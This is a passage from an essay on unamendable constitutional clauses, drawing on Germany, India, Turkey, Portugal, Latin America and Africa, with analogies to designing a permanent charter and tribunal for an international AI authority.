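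In its judgment of 3 March 2004, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described Article 79(3) as an exception that judges must interpret narrowly. Legislators may modify, restrict or abolish a basic right by constitutional amendment, provided they leave the principles of Articles 1 and 20 intact. Another article of the Basic Law forbids laws that touch the essential content of a basic right, but the court held that this binds ordinary statutes and not amendments. Legislators could therefore amend the right to privacy of the home except where human dignity depended on it.

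Within that exception, the judges held that everyone has a core of private life that the state may not enter, however serious the crime, and that people usually live it at home. This core includes intimate conversations with close family and trusted friends, and confession to a priest. A conversation about a specific crime normally falls outside it, even between husband and wife. When a conversation turns out to be protected, officers must switch off the microphone, destroy the recording, and make no use of what they heard.

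The amendment contained none of those rules about stopping surveillance and destroying recordings. The judges derived them from human dignity and upheld the amendment by reading it to authorise only surveillance that followed them. They then found the statute on police surveillance partly unconstitutional. It did not sufficiently protect conversations with people close to the suspect, lacked an adequate rule on when to stop, and covered some crimes that were not serious enough to justify surveillance. The Bundestag rewrote the statute in 2005.

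Two judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, dissented for much the same reason as the dissenters of 1970. They thought the eternity clause made the amendment void, because the amendment's text permitted surveillance that violated dignity. They objected that the majority had instead used the clause to save the amendment by reading in limits that the text lacked.

The objection is a good one, but the majority's approach gave the people under surveillance real protection. The police must follow the rewritten statute, which is stricter because of the clause. However, nobody can tell what the amended constitution permits just by reading it. A tribunal for an AI authority could likewise uphold an amendment exempting small laboratories from inspection, but read in an exception for any laboratory able to build a catastrophic system. That might save the mandate, but it would leave governments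 unsure what they had voted for until the tribunal ruled.

### The Lisbon judgment

The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 gave the European Union more powers and let its member states take more decisions by majority vote. A conservative member of the Bundestag, the parliamentary group of the Left party and several other complainants asked the Court to stop Germany from ratifying it. They based part of their case on the right to vote, arguing that if the Bundestag hands over too many of its powers, Germans elect a parliament that can no longer decide much, and that this violates the principle of democracy in Article 20.

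The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) accepted the argument in principle but found that the treaty did not go that far. The judges had no major constitutional objection to the treaty or the accompanying amendments to the Basic Law, but they objected to an accompanying statute because it gave the Bundestag and Bundesrat too little say in later changes to the Union's powers. Germany could not complete ratification until legislators fixed the statute, which they did that September. All eight judges agreed on the result and seven on the reasons, and nobody published a dissent.

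The reasoning has had far more influence than the result. The judges relied on the same distinction Roznai draws between constituent power and the powers of parliament. They reasoned that the German people, in making the Basic Law, never authorised their representatives to give up the principles in Article 79(3), so the representatives can't do so by amendment or by treaty. The judges called these principles Germany's constitutional identity and claimed the power, known as identity review, to declare European law inapplicable in Germany if it violated them.

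They also listed decisions that a democracy must largely keep for itself: criminal law, the use of force by police and soldiers, taxing and spending, social policy, and culturally sensitive matters such as schools and religion. European integration cannot limit the Bundestag's right to approve each deployment of troops abroad. The list goes far beyond the dictatorship that Dehler had in mind. In 2004 the Court had called the clause an exception to be read narrowly, but in 2009 it drew conclusions about most areas of government from the single word "democratic".

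The two readings may be compatible, because an amendment leaves power in Germany, where the next parliament can change course, while a transfer to the Union is harder to reverse. That would justify more caution about transfers, but Scholtes doubts that the eternity clause is the right tool. He points to a 1974 ruling in which the Court also referred to the constitution's identity, but held that a transfer of powers could not change the basic structure "without a constitutional amendment", which implies that an amendment could. He thinks the reasons for limiting what a parliament may amend differ from the reasons for limiting European law, and that linking the two has a democratic drawback, because legislators lose the power to settle the matter by amendment.

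Mattias Wendel, a professor of public law at Leipzig, is more worried about vagueness. In *Constitutional Core Areas and European Law*, he notes that Germany has ratified every amendment to the European treaties despite the Court's warnings, but argues that the warnings have created a "fog of identity". On his account, German politicians avoid projects that the Court might well have allowed, because nobody knows exactly where the limits lie and a mistake could not be corrected without a new constitution. His main example is the debate about eurobonds, which would have pooled government borrowing. In 2012 Christine Lagarde, then head of the International Monetary Fund, reportedly threatened to leave the room if anybody mentioned Karlsruhe, the Court's home city, again.

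The judgment also matters to anyone drafting a permanent charter for an AI authority, because Germany would presumably be asked to sign it. The judges held that transfers of power to the Union must be limited in scope and in principle revocable, that Germany must remain free to leave, and that the Union may not decide its own powers. They also ruled out blanket authorisations. If the Court applied the same test to an AI authority, Germany could probably accept a mandate that members cannot amend, but only if it could withdraw from the whole arrangement. A duty to take "all necessary measures" against catastrophe might also be too open-ended to pass. Amending the Basic Law would not remove these limits, because they come from the part that legislators cannot amend.

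### No amendment struck down

The Court has never struck down an amendment to the Basic Law under Article 79(3). It has upheld the surveillance amendments, those that came with the Lisbon Treaty, and two others that caused bitter disputes. In 1991 it accepted an amendment confirming that the former owners of land expropriated in the Soviet occupation zone between 1945 and 1949 would not get it back. In 1996 it accepted severe restrictions on the right to asylum, and held that legislators could have abolished the right altogether.

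The Court came closest in 2020, when it voided the statute approving an international patent court by five votes to three. Only a few dozen members of the Bundestag had voted on the statute, and the judges thought it needed a two-thirds majority. They objected to the procedure, and the Bundestag passed the statute again later that year with the votes it needed. Wendel explains that the judges voided the first version by treating the error as a violation of the core of the right to vote, which the eternity clause protects. The three dissenters thought that this would needlessly restrict politicians.

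The fact that no amendment has been struck down is hard to interpret. The clause may deter anyone from proposing an amendment that would violate it, or it may forbid only things that no postwar German majority has wanted to do. There is some evidence of deterrence. At reunification, the East needed time to adapt its laws, so the Unification Treaty let them depart temporarily from the Basic Law. *German Constitutionalism* quotes the condition that these departures be compatible with the principles in Article 79(3). The treaty's negotiators took the limit into account without waiting for a court. Eurobonds are another example, although some politicians who opposed them on economic grounds no doubt welcomed a constitutional excuse.

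### Seventy amendments around a fixed core

German legislators have amended the rest of the Basic Law freely. Kommers counts 46 amending acts by 1999, compared with 17 amendments to the United States Constitution between 1791 and 1999. According to *Does Germany's Basic Law need an update?* (2026), the German total has since reached about 70.

Some of these changes were drastic. The original text gave the Federation no explicit power to raise an army, and the Social Democrats argued in the early 1950s that it could not have one. Amendments in 1954 and 1956 authorised rearmament and conscription. The emergency amendments of 1968 let the federal government take on extra powers during an invasion or serious unrest, and drew violent protests. Amendments in the early 1990s adapted the text to reunification and closer European integration. Kommers observes that all three rounds of amendments came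 when a two-thirds majority was fairly easy to find.

The total of 70 amendments partly reflects how much detail the drafters put in the constitution. At least 60 of the original 146 articles dealt with relations between the Federation and the Länder, and many others dealt with temporary matters such as refugees and the status of Berlin. A constitution that leaves such things to ordinary statutes needs fewer amendments. The total therefore shows that a permanent core doesn't prevent frequent change elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how adaptable Germany is compared with other countries.

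The borrowing rules are a recent example of policy written into a constitution. In 2009 legislators added a "debt brake", which limited the Federation's structural deficit, the part that doesn't depend on the economic cycle, to 0.35% of national output. In March 2025, with war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection, legislators loosened the limit within a few weeks. They exempted most defence spending, created a 500 billion euro fund for infrastructure, and gave the Länder some room to borrow.

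The larger parties nearly lost the chance to amend the constitution. In the newly elected Bundestag, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Left together held more than a third of the seats, enough to block any amendment. The larger parties therefore recalled the outgoing Bundestag to vote days before the new one met. Opponents asked the Constitutional Court to stop the vote, but it refused, and the changes passed. If an AI authority's charter contained a limit on computing power that only two-thirds of the members could change, an urgent correction could also depend on lucky timing.

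### Protecting the Court itself

For more than 70 years, the Constitutional Court, which enforces the eternity clause, was itself weakly protected. The Basic Law established the Court, but an ordinary statute fixed the number of judges, their twelve-year terms, their retirement age and the ban on reappointing them. A bare majority in the Bundestag could have changed that statute. For example, it could have added a third panel of judges, filled it with supporters and sent every sensitive case there, all without changing the text of Article 79(3).

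Governing majorities quickly took over the constitutional courts in Hungary after 2010 and in Poland after 2015. Because of these takeovers and the AfD's growth in Germany, the Bundestag and Bundesrat moved the main rules about the Federal Constitutional Court into the Basic Law in December 2024, where changing them takes two-thirds of both chambers. Eurac Research's *The resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* describes the purpose as safeguarding the Court's structural integrity. The amendment also allows a statute to let one chamber fill a vacancy that the other has left open for too long, in case a minority blocks the election of new judges.

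Electing a judge takes a two-thirds majority, which forces the parties to agree on moderate candidates. That requirement is still only in the statute, so a simple majority could repeal it and choose the next judges alone. Legislators had reason to hesitate to put it in the constitution, since doing so would have strengthened any party that wanted to obstruct the election of judges.

The new rules are not part of the permanent core, so a two-thirds majority could still pack the Court by amendment. The rule of law in Article 20 presumably sets some limit, but in 1970 the Court allowed legislators to replace judges with a parliamentary body in one field. If the rules about the Court were unamendable, however, a parliament could never fix a court that had become corrupt or unworkable. A high but passable threshold seems a reasonable compromise. An AI authority would face the same choice about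 its tribunal, and it would be a mistake to make the mandate permanent but let a simple majority appoint the judges.

### Article 146 and a new constitution

The Basic Law also provides, in Article 146, that it ceases to apply on the day when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. In 1949 this referred to reunification. When reunification came in 1990, the eastern Länder joined the existing Federal Republic under a different article, and legislators kept Article 146 but revised its wording. Some Germans still think the country should have written a new constitution then.

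The Court held in its Lisbon judgment that Article 79(3) prevents parliament, whatever its majority, from making Germany a member state of a European federation. The German people would have to decide that directly, and Article 146 confirms their right to do so.

Michael Hein, a political scientist who catalogues entrenchment clauses, no longer classes Article 79(3) as an absolute ban. He reasons that if the constitution allows its whole text to be lawfully replaced, the principles in Articles 1 and 20 are very hard, but not legally impossible, to change.

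The opposing view is that Hein's argument confuses amendment with replacement. Article 79(3) forbids certain amendments, and no amendment can get around it. On Roznai's theory, a people may always replace its constitution, whether or not the old text mentions it. Some German scholars go further and argue that a constitution adopted under Article 146 would still have to respect dignity and democracy, because legislators rewrote that article in 1990 under their amending power, and that power could not authorise anything that Article 79(3) prohibits.

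The Court has not decided whether the universal nature of dignity, freedom and equality might bind even the people when they make a new constitution. It raised the question in 2009 but said that it need not answer it. Article 146 also settles little in practice, because it sets no procedure and leaves open who may call a constituent assembly, whether voters must approve the result in a referendum, and by what majority.

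If an unamendable clause is one that the amendment procedure can't change, the opposing view is right that Article 79(3) qualifies. Hein's point matters more for judging how dangerous such a clause is. Germans who came to believe that one of their permanent principles was a terrible mistake would have a lawful way to replace the constitution. The founders of an AI authority could write a similar provision for replacing its charter, but someone other than the member governments would have to adopt the new one. Otherwise, those governments could easily use the provision to get around the ban on amendment.

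### One country's evidence

Germany is the best evidence that a constitution can keep a fixed core while everything else in it is constantly revised. Its constitution has done so for more than 75 years, through rearmament, reunification and the transfer of many powers to the European Union. German judges have enforced the core without halting ordinary politics, though Wendel may be right that they have made politicians too cautious about Europe.

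Germany's record is much weaker evidence that the core would survive an attack. No party hostile to democracy has come near a two-thirds majority since 1949. The drafters also changed many other things that had helped destroy the Weimar Republic. They stripped the president of emergency powers, allowed the Bundestag to remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, and made it possible to ban anti-democratic parties. Postwar Germany also had rapid economic growth and powerful allies with troops on its soil. With one country and so many differences from 1933, nobody can work out how much Article 79(3) contributed to democracy's survival.

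The Court's authority also depends on a habit of compliance. When it found fault with the surveillance law in 2004, the Bundestag rewrote the law, and when it delayed ratification of the Lisbon Treaty, the government waited. The judges have no police force, so they rely on politicians who expect defiance to hurt them politically and on a public that broadly trusts the Court. A new AI tribunal would have no such record of compliance when it had to order the United States or China to stop training a model.

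Even Dehler's modest aim assumed that judges, soldiers and civil servants would care whether a dictatorship had visibly broken the law, since otherwise the breach would not weaken it. For an AI authority, the corresponding people would be its inspectors, officials in national ministries and engineers at the companies, many of whom would owe their jobs to the government that was breaking the charter.

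## How other countries' unamendable clauses were stretched, changed or evaded

No majority in Germany has ever been determined to abolish what the eternity clause protects. In other countries, some judges extended the protected core far beyond the clause's wording, or found one in a constitution that had no such clause. Portugal's legislators rewrote the list of what was protected, and several presidents left their countries' clauses in place but evaded them.

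### India's unwritten core

India's constitution, in force since 1950, has no unamendable clause. Parliament can change most of it by a two-thirds vote in each house, though changes to some parts also need the approval of half the state legislatures. But in 1973 the Supreme Court decided that the constitution had a core that nobody could amend, and it has added to that core since.

The dispute began after independence, when governments wanted to break up the great estates and landowners sued to defend their fundamental rights. In 1951 India's Parliament added a Ninth Schedule to the constitution, a list of statutes that nobody could challenge for violating those rights. According to the Supreme Court's *I.R. Goelho (Dead) By LRs v. State of Tamil Nadu & Ors* (2007), which recounts this history, the list began with 13 land-reform laws. By 1995 its numbering had reached 284, and many of the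 additions had nothing to do with land.

At first the Court let Parliament amend fundamental rights as it liked. In 1967 it reversed itself by six votes to five, holding that no amendment could take them away. Parliament then amended the constitution to restore its own power. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged this and several other amendments, and in April 1973 thirteen judges decided his case by seven votes to six. The majority agreed that Parliament could amend the articles on fundamental rights, but held that it could not alter the constitution's "basic structure". This became known as the basic structure doctrine, which rests on the idea that permission to amend a constitution does not include permission to destroy it.

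The day after the ruling, the government retaliated by passing over the three most senior candidates for chief justice, all of whom had voted with the majority, and choosing a dissenter. The three judges resigned.

In June 1975 a lower court annulled the election of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, for corrupt practices. While her appeal was pending, Parliament passed an amendment that made her election valid regardless of any court order. The Supreme Court struck the amendment down, though it upheld her election on other grounds. By then she had declared a state of emergency, and in 1976 Parliament added two clauses to the constitution, one removing every limit on its amending power and the other barring all courts from questioning an amendment.

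In *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (1980), the Supreme Court of India struck down both the clause that gave Parliament unlimited power to amend the constitution and the clause that barred courts from reviewing amendments. It reasoned that Parliament could not use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one, and that a limit no court can enforce hardly limits anybody. Similar reasoning would prevent members of an AI authority from amending their voting rule so that they could use it to change a protected mandate.

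The doctrine helped to defeat an attempt to free Parliament from all limits. But at the height of the emergency, the same Court had ruled that people jailed without trial could not challenge their detention even if it was illegal. It struck down the two clauses only after voters had removed Gandhi in 1977 and her successors had restored many of the rights she suspended. Gandhi was back in office when the Court struck them down, and she did not defy the ruling.

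Nobody has a complete list of what the basic structure contains. The Supreme Court of India decides case by case whether a feature belongs to it, considering the feature's place in the constitution, its purpose, and what would happen to the country's government without it. In 2014, when senior judges chose new judges themselves, Parliament voted with nobody against to create a commission in which ministers and outsiders would help appoint judges. Sixteen of the 29 state assemblies ratified the amendment. In 2015 the Court voided it as a threat to judicial independence, which left senior judges in charge of appointments.

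In *Author Interview*, a discussion of her 2021 book on eternity clauses, the constitutional scholar Suteu cites this ruling and a similar one in Colombia as examples of judges blocking reasonable democratic reform. Indian judges had more reason than most to distrust ministers, given what happened in 1973, but they were still ruling on who would choose their own successors. If an AI authority's tribunal could find unwritten parts of the permanent mandate, it might well rule that its own method of appointment was one of them.

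### Headscarves, early elections and security vetting

Article 4 of Turkey's constitution forbids amending, or proposing to amend, the articles that make the state a democratic, secular and indivisible republic with Turkish as its language. In February 2008 parliament voted 411 to 103 to amend two other articles, on equality and education, so that women could wear headscarves at universities.

The Constitutional Court could review amendments only for procedural faults, but in June it annulled the changes by nine votes to two. It reasoned that Article 4 forbids even proposing a change to secularism, so proposing an amendment that undermined secularism was itself a procedural fault. With this argument, a court can treat any disagreement about what a protected principle means as a question of procedure.

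The judges had already used the protected principles against political parties. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (Suteu 2024) cites a count of 27 party bans in Turkey between 1961 and 2019, imposed on Kurdish parties as threats to national unity or on Islamist parties as threats to secularism. One of the banned parties, Welfare, had recently led the government. In July 2008 the Court came within one vote of banning the governing Justice and Development Party (AKP).

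The AKP eventually prevailed over the Court. In 2010 voters approved a package of amendments that enlarged the Court from 11 members to 17 and changed how they were chosen. That same year universities largely stopped enforcing the headscarf ban, which the Court had defended, even though no amendment had lifted it. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on unamendability in Europe, Garlicki and Roznai (2019) report the Turkish scholar Ergun Özbudun's view that the Court has since become very reluctant to review amendments, partly because of the governing party's almost total control of the judiciary.

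The Czech Constitutional Court also overruled a large majority, though the stakes were lower. The Czech constitution forbids changes to the essential requirements of a democratic state under the rule of law. After the government fell in 2009, nearly all parties wanted early elections. The regular way to dissolve parliament was slow, so they passed a one-off constitutional act that shortened its term, by 172 votes to 9 in the lower house. Nobody had challenged a similar act in 1998, but this time a deputy who stood to lose his seat did. The Court annulled the act, objecting that legislators had made an exception for a single case instead of a general rule. Within days parliament passed a general rule that let the lower house dissolve itself, but the parties' agreement broke down and elections took place as originally scheduled, in 2010.

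The judges had a point, since a parliament that can suspend the constitution for one occasion could later lengthen its own term in the same way. But they had cancelled an election to protect democracy when almost no elected politician thought it was in danger.

Slovakia has no eternity clause. A 2014 amendment required judges and judicial candidates to pass vetting by the national security authority. On 30 January 2019 the Constitutional Court declared this void because it violated an "implicit substantive core" of the constitution, which included democracy, the separation of powers and the independence of judges. Garlicki and Roznai describe this as the first time a European court had struck down an amendment for violating an unwritten core. Courts in India and Colombia had done so earlier.

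At the end of 2020, Slovak legislators amended the constitution to bar the Court from reviewing constitutional amendments. The clause took effect, although Indian judges had voided a very similar one in 1980. An unwritten core depends on others accepting that judges may define it, and the Slovak judges had claimed that power for less than two years.

Judges in India and Slovakia both found that amendments affecting how people become or remain judges threatened an implied unamendable core. They may be right that independent courts are essential to everything else. The founders of an AI authority could largely avoid having its tribunal rule on its own protection by stating in the charter whether the permanent clause covers the tribunal.

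### Permanent socialism in Portugal

Portugal is the best evidence of what happens when founders make a policy permanent. Soldiers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974, and the revolutionary governments that followed nationalised the banks, the insurers and much of heavy industry. The 1976 constitution committed the country to a transition to socialism and described the nationalisations as irreversible conquests of the working classes.

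It also listed many matters that no amendment could change. Many were familiar, such as the republic, the separation of church and state, free elections and independent courts. But the list also included collective ownership of the main means of production, land and natural resources; the elimination of monopolies and large estates; democratic planning of the economy; and a role for grassroots committees in local government.

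Government policy in Portugal soon diverged from the unamendable economic items. A centre-right alliance won the elections of 1979 and 1980. Legislation in 1983 let private firms back into banking and insurance without technically reversing any nationalisation. Portugal joined the European Community in 1986 and was adapting to a common market built on competition when a 1988 law let the state sell up to 49% of a nationalised company.

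In 1989 a two-thirds majority of Portugal's parliament rewrote the list of protected principles and the constitution's economic articles together. Parliament replaced collective ownership on the list with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative sectors. It also replaced planning with "economic plans" within a mixed economy and removed the grassroots committees. Lawyers who defended two-step amendment had expected parliament to lift a protection in one vote and change the protected article in another.

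The constitutional lawyer Carlos Blanco de Morais has estimated that treating the nationalisations as irreversible cost more than five billion euros. The protected list was only partly responsible for the delay, because any amendment needed two-thirds of parliament and therefore the support of the Socialist Party, which agreed to the economic changes only in 1988. The list probably made the Socialists slower to agree. It also led lawyers to spend a decade arguing about whether the change would be legal.

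The list still includes the republic, free elections, the independence of the courts and the separation of church and state. Parties have proposed changes to the list several times since 1989, and every proposal has failed. One assembly wrote a single clause to protect both the basic features of a free state and an economic programme, and only the programme needed rewriting after 13 years. This is an unusually clean comparison, but nobody in Portugal has seriously tried to restore the monarchy or abolish elections, so the surviving items have not been tested much.

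The founders of an AI authority would be writing soon after a shock, as the Portuguese were, and might be just as sure of their methods. They might, for example, put a rule in the permanent core that only governments may own the largest data centres. If the rule proved unworkable, the members would probably find a way to drop it, as Portugal did. They might then feel free to drop the rest of the core. This did not happen in Portugal, perhaps because the two parties that rewrote the economic items firmly supported the others.

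Spain wrote its constitution two years after Portugal and banned no amendments. Before the monarchy or the basic principles of the state can change, two-thirds of each house must approve, parliament must dissolve, two-thirds of each new house must approve again, and voters must agree in a referendum. Nobody has completed this procedure. Spain's basic principles have lasted about as long as Portugal's even though no clause makes them unamendable, which makes it harder to credit the Portuguese list with protecting Portugal's principles.

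### Presidents who wanted another term

Presidents seeking another term have put more pressure on unamendable clauses than anyone else. *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (Suteu, 2017) explains that drafters often make term limits unamendable after a dictatorship or a war to guarantee the settlement between former enemies. Without that guarantee, each side would be reluctant to hand over power, since the winner could keep it for life.

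Honduras had one of the strictest unamendable clauses. Its 1982 constitution barred anyone who had held the presidency from holding it again, and anyone who proposed changing this rule was to lose public office immediately. Another article made the ban on re-election unamendable and also protected itself, so the ban could not be lawfully amended by repealing that article first. In June 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a non-binding poll about calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents took this as a bid for re-election, which he denied, and soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica.

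In December 2012 the Honduran Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. Hernández became president in January 2014. In April 2015 the new judges ruled, on a petition from a former president and a group of legislators, that the ban on presidential re-election did not apply because it violated the rights to free speech and political participation. The doctrine of unconstitutional amendments normally protects a constitution from changes, but the judges used its reasoning to disable part of the original text without an amendment. Hernández won a second term in 2017, in an election so irregular that the head of the Organization of American States called for a new one. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that the region's human rights convention gives presidents no right to indefinite re-election,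 but by then Hernández was already serving his second term.

El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, got past a similar clause in stages. Article 248 of the constitution forbids any amendment to the rules on alternation in the presidency, and another article obliges citizens to revolt if anyone violates that principle. On 1 May 2021, its first day in session, a new Legislative Assembly controlled by Bukele's party dismissed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber. That September their replacements reinterpreted the constitution to allow him a second consecutive term, which he won in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote.

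The Assembly then made the constitution easier to amend. Previously, one assembly had to pass an amendment and the next had to ratify it after an election. From January 2025 a single assembly could do both with a three-quarters majority. On 31 July 2025 legislators voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six, and abolish the run-off, passing and ratifying the changes on the same day. Supporters argued that voters should be free to keep a president they like, and Bukele pointed out that most developed countries let voters re-elect a head of government indefinitely. These are reasonable arguments about term limits, but they do not show that the Assembly had the power to amend an article the constitution made unamendable.

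Niger's 1999 constitution limited presidents to two terms and made the limit unamendable, along with an amnesty for the soldiers behind two earlier coups. As President Mamadou Tandja's second term neared its end in 2009, he proposed a referendum on an entirely new constitution that would keep him in office for three more years. The Constitutional Court ruled against him. He dissolved parliament, took emergency powers, and dissolved the Court too. The opposition boycotted the referendum that August, and officials announced that 92% of voters had approved the new constitution.

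Tandja lasted only six more months. The West African regional bloc suspended Niger, foreign donors cut aid, and in February 2010 soldiers deposed him. A new constitution that year restored the unamendable two-term limit, and the next elected president, Mahamadou Issoufou, stepped down in 2021 after two terms. Soldiers overthrew his successor in 2023.

### Replacing the whole constitution

Tandja's method has worked better elsewhere. Congo-Brazzaville's 2002 constitution barred any amendment to the number of presidential terms, so in 2015 President Denis Sassou Nguesso held a referendum on a new constitution. He won the next two elections under it. Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, replaced a constitution with a similar clause in March 2020 and won a third term that October, though soldiers removed him less than a year later. In both countries, supporters argued that terms served under the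 old constitution no longer counted.

Roznai's theory leaves the people free to make a new constitution, and these presidents exploited that freedom. A president who controls the referendum can claim to speak for the people, and the old clause provides no test of whether the people made the new constitution or the president staged it.

Hungary shows that a party can do the same by ordinary parliamentary means. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 with about 53% of the vote, and replaced the constitution the following year without a referendum. The old constitution had no eternity clause. The Hungarian scholar Gábor Halmai, as summarised by Garlicki and Roznai, thinks one would have made no difference, because the new government could still have written a new constitution. He adds that Poland's government needed neither an amendment nor a new constitution after 2015, because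 it could pass unconstitutional statutes without objection from a compliant tribunal.

Evasion of presidential term limits is better documented than most of this subject. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), by the legal scholar Mila Versteeg and four co-authors, covers presidents around the world from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time in office tried to stay longer. None simply ignored the constitution. About two-thirds of the attempts were to amend it, while others relied on a new constitution, a friendly court, a loyal stand-in or a delayed election. Roughly a third of the attempts failed, usually because of public resistance and rarely because of judges.

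The survey suggests that a president blocked from one legal route can try several others. Most of the term limits it covered could be amended, however, so it does not measure how well unamendable ones work.

### Text, judges and political support

Honduras's clause failed because the legislature had replaced the judges who applied it. Better drafting would have made little difference, since the clause already covered both the term limit and itself, and set penalties for anyone who proposed a change. El Salvador's legislature also replaced judges, and in both countries this happened well before anyone changed the rule on re-election. An AI authority's members should therefore worry about its mandate as soon as a majority starts dismissing members of the tribunal, even if nobody has yet mentioned the mandate.

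Drafting mattered somewhat more in Niger, Guinea and Congo, where the clauses covered revision of the constitution but not its replacement. A rule on replacement could partly close that gap, but Niger's President Tandja dissolved a court that had ruled against him, and a more thorough clause would not have stopped him.

In Niger the clause achieved roughly what Thomas Dehler had hoped the German one would. Tandja had to break the constitution openly, which gave the opposition, the regional bloc and foreign donors a clear violation to point to. Bukele broke a similar clause but faced much milder consequences. He was extremely popular after crushing El Salvador's gangs, and the United States government defended the change. The outcomes differed more because of the presidents' political support than because of the wording of the clauses.

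Colombia is the best example of a limit that held. President Álvaro Uribe had already won one extension of the term limit and wanted a third term in 2010. His supporters in Congress passed a law calling a referendum, and he was popular enough to win it. The Constitutional Court blocked the referendum, partly because of irregularities in the campaign for it and partly because a third term would have upset the balance of the constitution so badly that it amounted to replacing it. Colombia has no unamendable clause, so the judges relied on an implied limit on amendments. Uribe accepted the ruling, and his former defence minister won the election. Independent judges and a president willing to obey them protected Colombia's term limit better than the elaborate text protected the one in Honduras.

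For an AI authority, political support would mean that the most powerful members were willing to punish a government that broke the charter. A permanent clause could help them agree that a breach had occurred. It could do less about governments that never joined, which could build a forbidden system without having to amend or evade the charter. Ukraine's constitution forbids amendments that violate the country's territorial indivisibility, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014, which Suteu calls a blunt demonstration of how little such a principle can do.

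### Suteu's criticism

Silvia Suteu worries more about eternity clauses that succeed than about good ones that fail. Pozsár-Szentmiklósy (2025), in *Review of Silvia Suteu, Eternity Clauses in Democratic Constitutionalism*, notes that her book examines the constitutions of 83 countries, including many that scholars of the subject usually ignore, and judges all of them by their democratic legitimacy. She finds that eternity clauses often protect things that have little to do with liberal democracy.

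Romania is one of the main examples in *Unamendability and Exclusion* (Suteu, 2018). Suteu argues that the drafters made a nationalist project central to an otherwise liberal constitution by permanently defining the state as "national" and "unitary" and entrenching its official language. Romania's Hungarian minority of about a million people cannot change that definition by winning elections. In Turkey, judges banned a Kurdish party that had campaigned for cultural and political rights. Israel has no written unamendable clause, but in 1965 its Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a mainly Arab list from an election because the list did not accept the state's Jewish character, although no statute authorized the exclusion. In Suteu's view, judges in these cases narrowed what people may argue for in politics. Unamendable clauses in Fiji and some other countries also protect immunity for people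 who took part in coups.

Suteu also objects that judges use these clauses to block reasonable reforms, not just in emergencies, and that people have hardly any way to get rid of a clause that turns out badly. In her interview, she says that revolution will often do too much damage in countries that are already fragile, which are also the ones most likely to adopt such clauses.

Defenders of unamendability reply that Suteu has shown what drafters should leave out. Garlicki and Roznai accept that amendments can erode a democracy and see a role for unamendable clauses in protecting a "minimum core" of democratic institutions. A clause that covered only free elections, independent courts and basic rights would give a government no excuse to suppress a minority language. EUCANET's *Friends or Foes?* reports an argument by Hungarian and Polish scholars that such a clause would at least have signalled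 to the European Union that something was wrong. Suteu answers that populists are as comfortable using these clauses as their opponents are, particularly once they control the courts. A movement strong enough to write its own constitution can also add its own unamendable clauses, which its successors will then have trouble undoing.

A German case from 2017 supports the reply. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to ban the NPD, a neo-Nazi party, because it had no realistic chance of achieving its aims. According to Suteu, the judges held that although the eternity clause rules out a monarchy and a centralised state, a party may lawfully campaign for either because countries with those systems can still be free democracies. German law thus lets people argue for changes that parliament may not enact, while in Honduras, at least on paper, an official could lose his post for making such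 a proposal.

The reply seems right about what should go into a permanent clause, but it does not address Suteu's point about who interprets it. Turkish judges used "secular", a word that looked harmless in a liberal constitution, to keep women with headscarves out of universities. "Catastrophe" leaves even more room for interpretation, and an AI authority could decide that a government campaigning to abolish it was a danger in itself. Founders who want a permanent mandate should therefore also protect the right to criticise it and to propose its repeal. Such a right would not have harmed Honduras, since proposing an amendment doesn't change the constitution.

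### Attempts that left no record

Scholars know about these cases because something dramatic happened. When a president decides that fighting an unamendable term limit isn't worth the trouble and retires, nobody writes an article about it. Failures of these clauses are therefore overrepresented among the known cases, by an unknown amount.

Such decisions occasionally leave evidence. The constitution of the Democratic Republic of Congo makes the president's two-term limit unamendable. President Joseph Kabila should have left office in December 2016, but his government kept postponing the election, and security forces killed dozens of protesters. The election took place in December 2018, and he did not stand. The clause may have been part of the reason, since it closed off the simplest legal route to staying in office, but the protests, the Catholic Church's opposition and pressure from abroad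 may also have contributed, and it is hard to tell how much the clause mattered even in a case this well documented.

The countries are not a representative sample either. The Turkish scholar Ali Acar, also cited by Garlicki and Roznai, finds that courts in well-functioning democracies refuse to review the content of amendments or never strike one down, while courts in troubled democracies are readier to intervene. Cases in which judges enforced a core therefore come disproportionately from countries that already had serious problems, and it would be a mistake to blame those problems on the clauses. Michael Hein's study of 153 court decisions partly corrects for this by including rulings that attracted little attention, but it cannot include disputes that never reached a court.

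## What counts across hundreds of constitutions show

Case histories overrepresent dramatic failures. Counting every constitution, including those whose unamendable clauses never caused trouble, partly corrects for this. The political scientist Michael Hein's Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses Dataset covers 860 written national constitutions from 1776 to the end of 2015. He meant it to include every national constitution of the period, along with later amendments that added, rewrote or deleted an unamendable clause.

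### How common the clauses are

Hein counts a provision as an entrenchment clause only if it adds to the constitution's general amendment procedure, so a two-thirds rule that covers the whole text doesn't qualify. Some clauses are temporary, such as the Greek ban on amending the constitution within five years of the last revision. Others apply only in certain situations, such as a war or a state of emergency. Hein divides the rest, which apply at all times, into "general constraints", which make selected provisions harder to change, and "general prohibitions", which are unamendable clauses.

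About four in five of the constitutions in force at the end of 2015 had at least one clause from these classes. That figure doesn't reliably show how often founders try to make something permanent, because a country can be counted just for banning amendments in wartime. Roznai, who counted only unamendable clauses, found them in 52 of the 306 constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944 (17%), 78 of the 286 enacted between 1945 and 1988 (27%), and 76 of the 143 enacted between 1989 and 2013 (53%).

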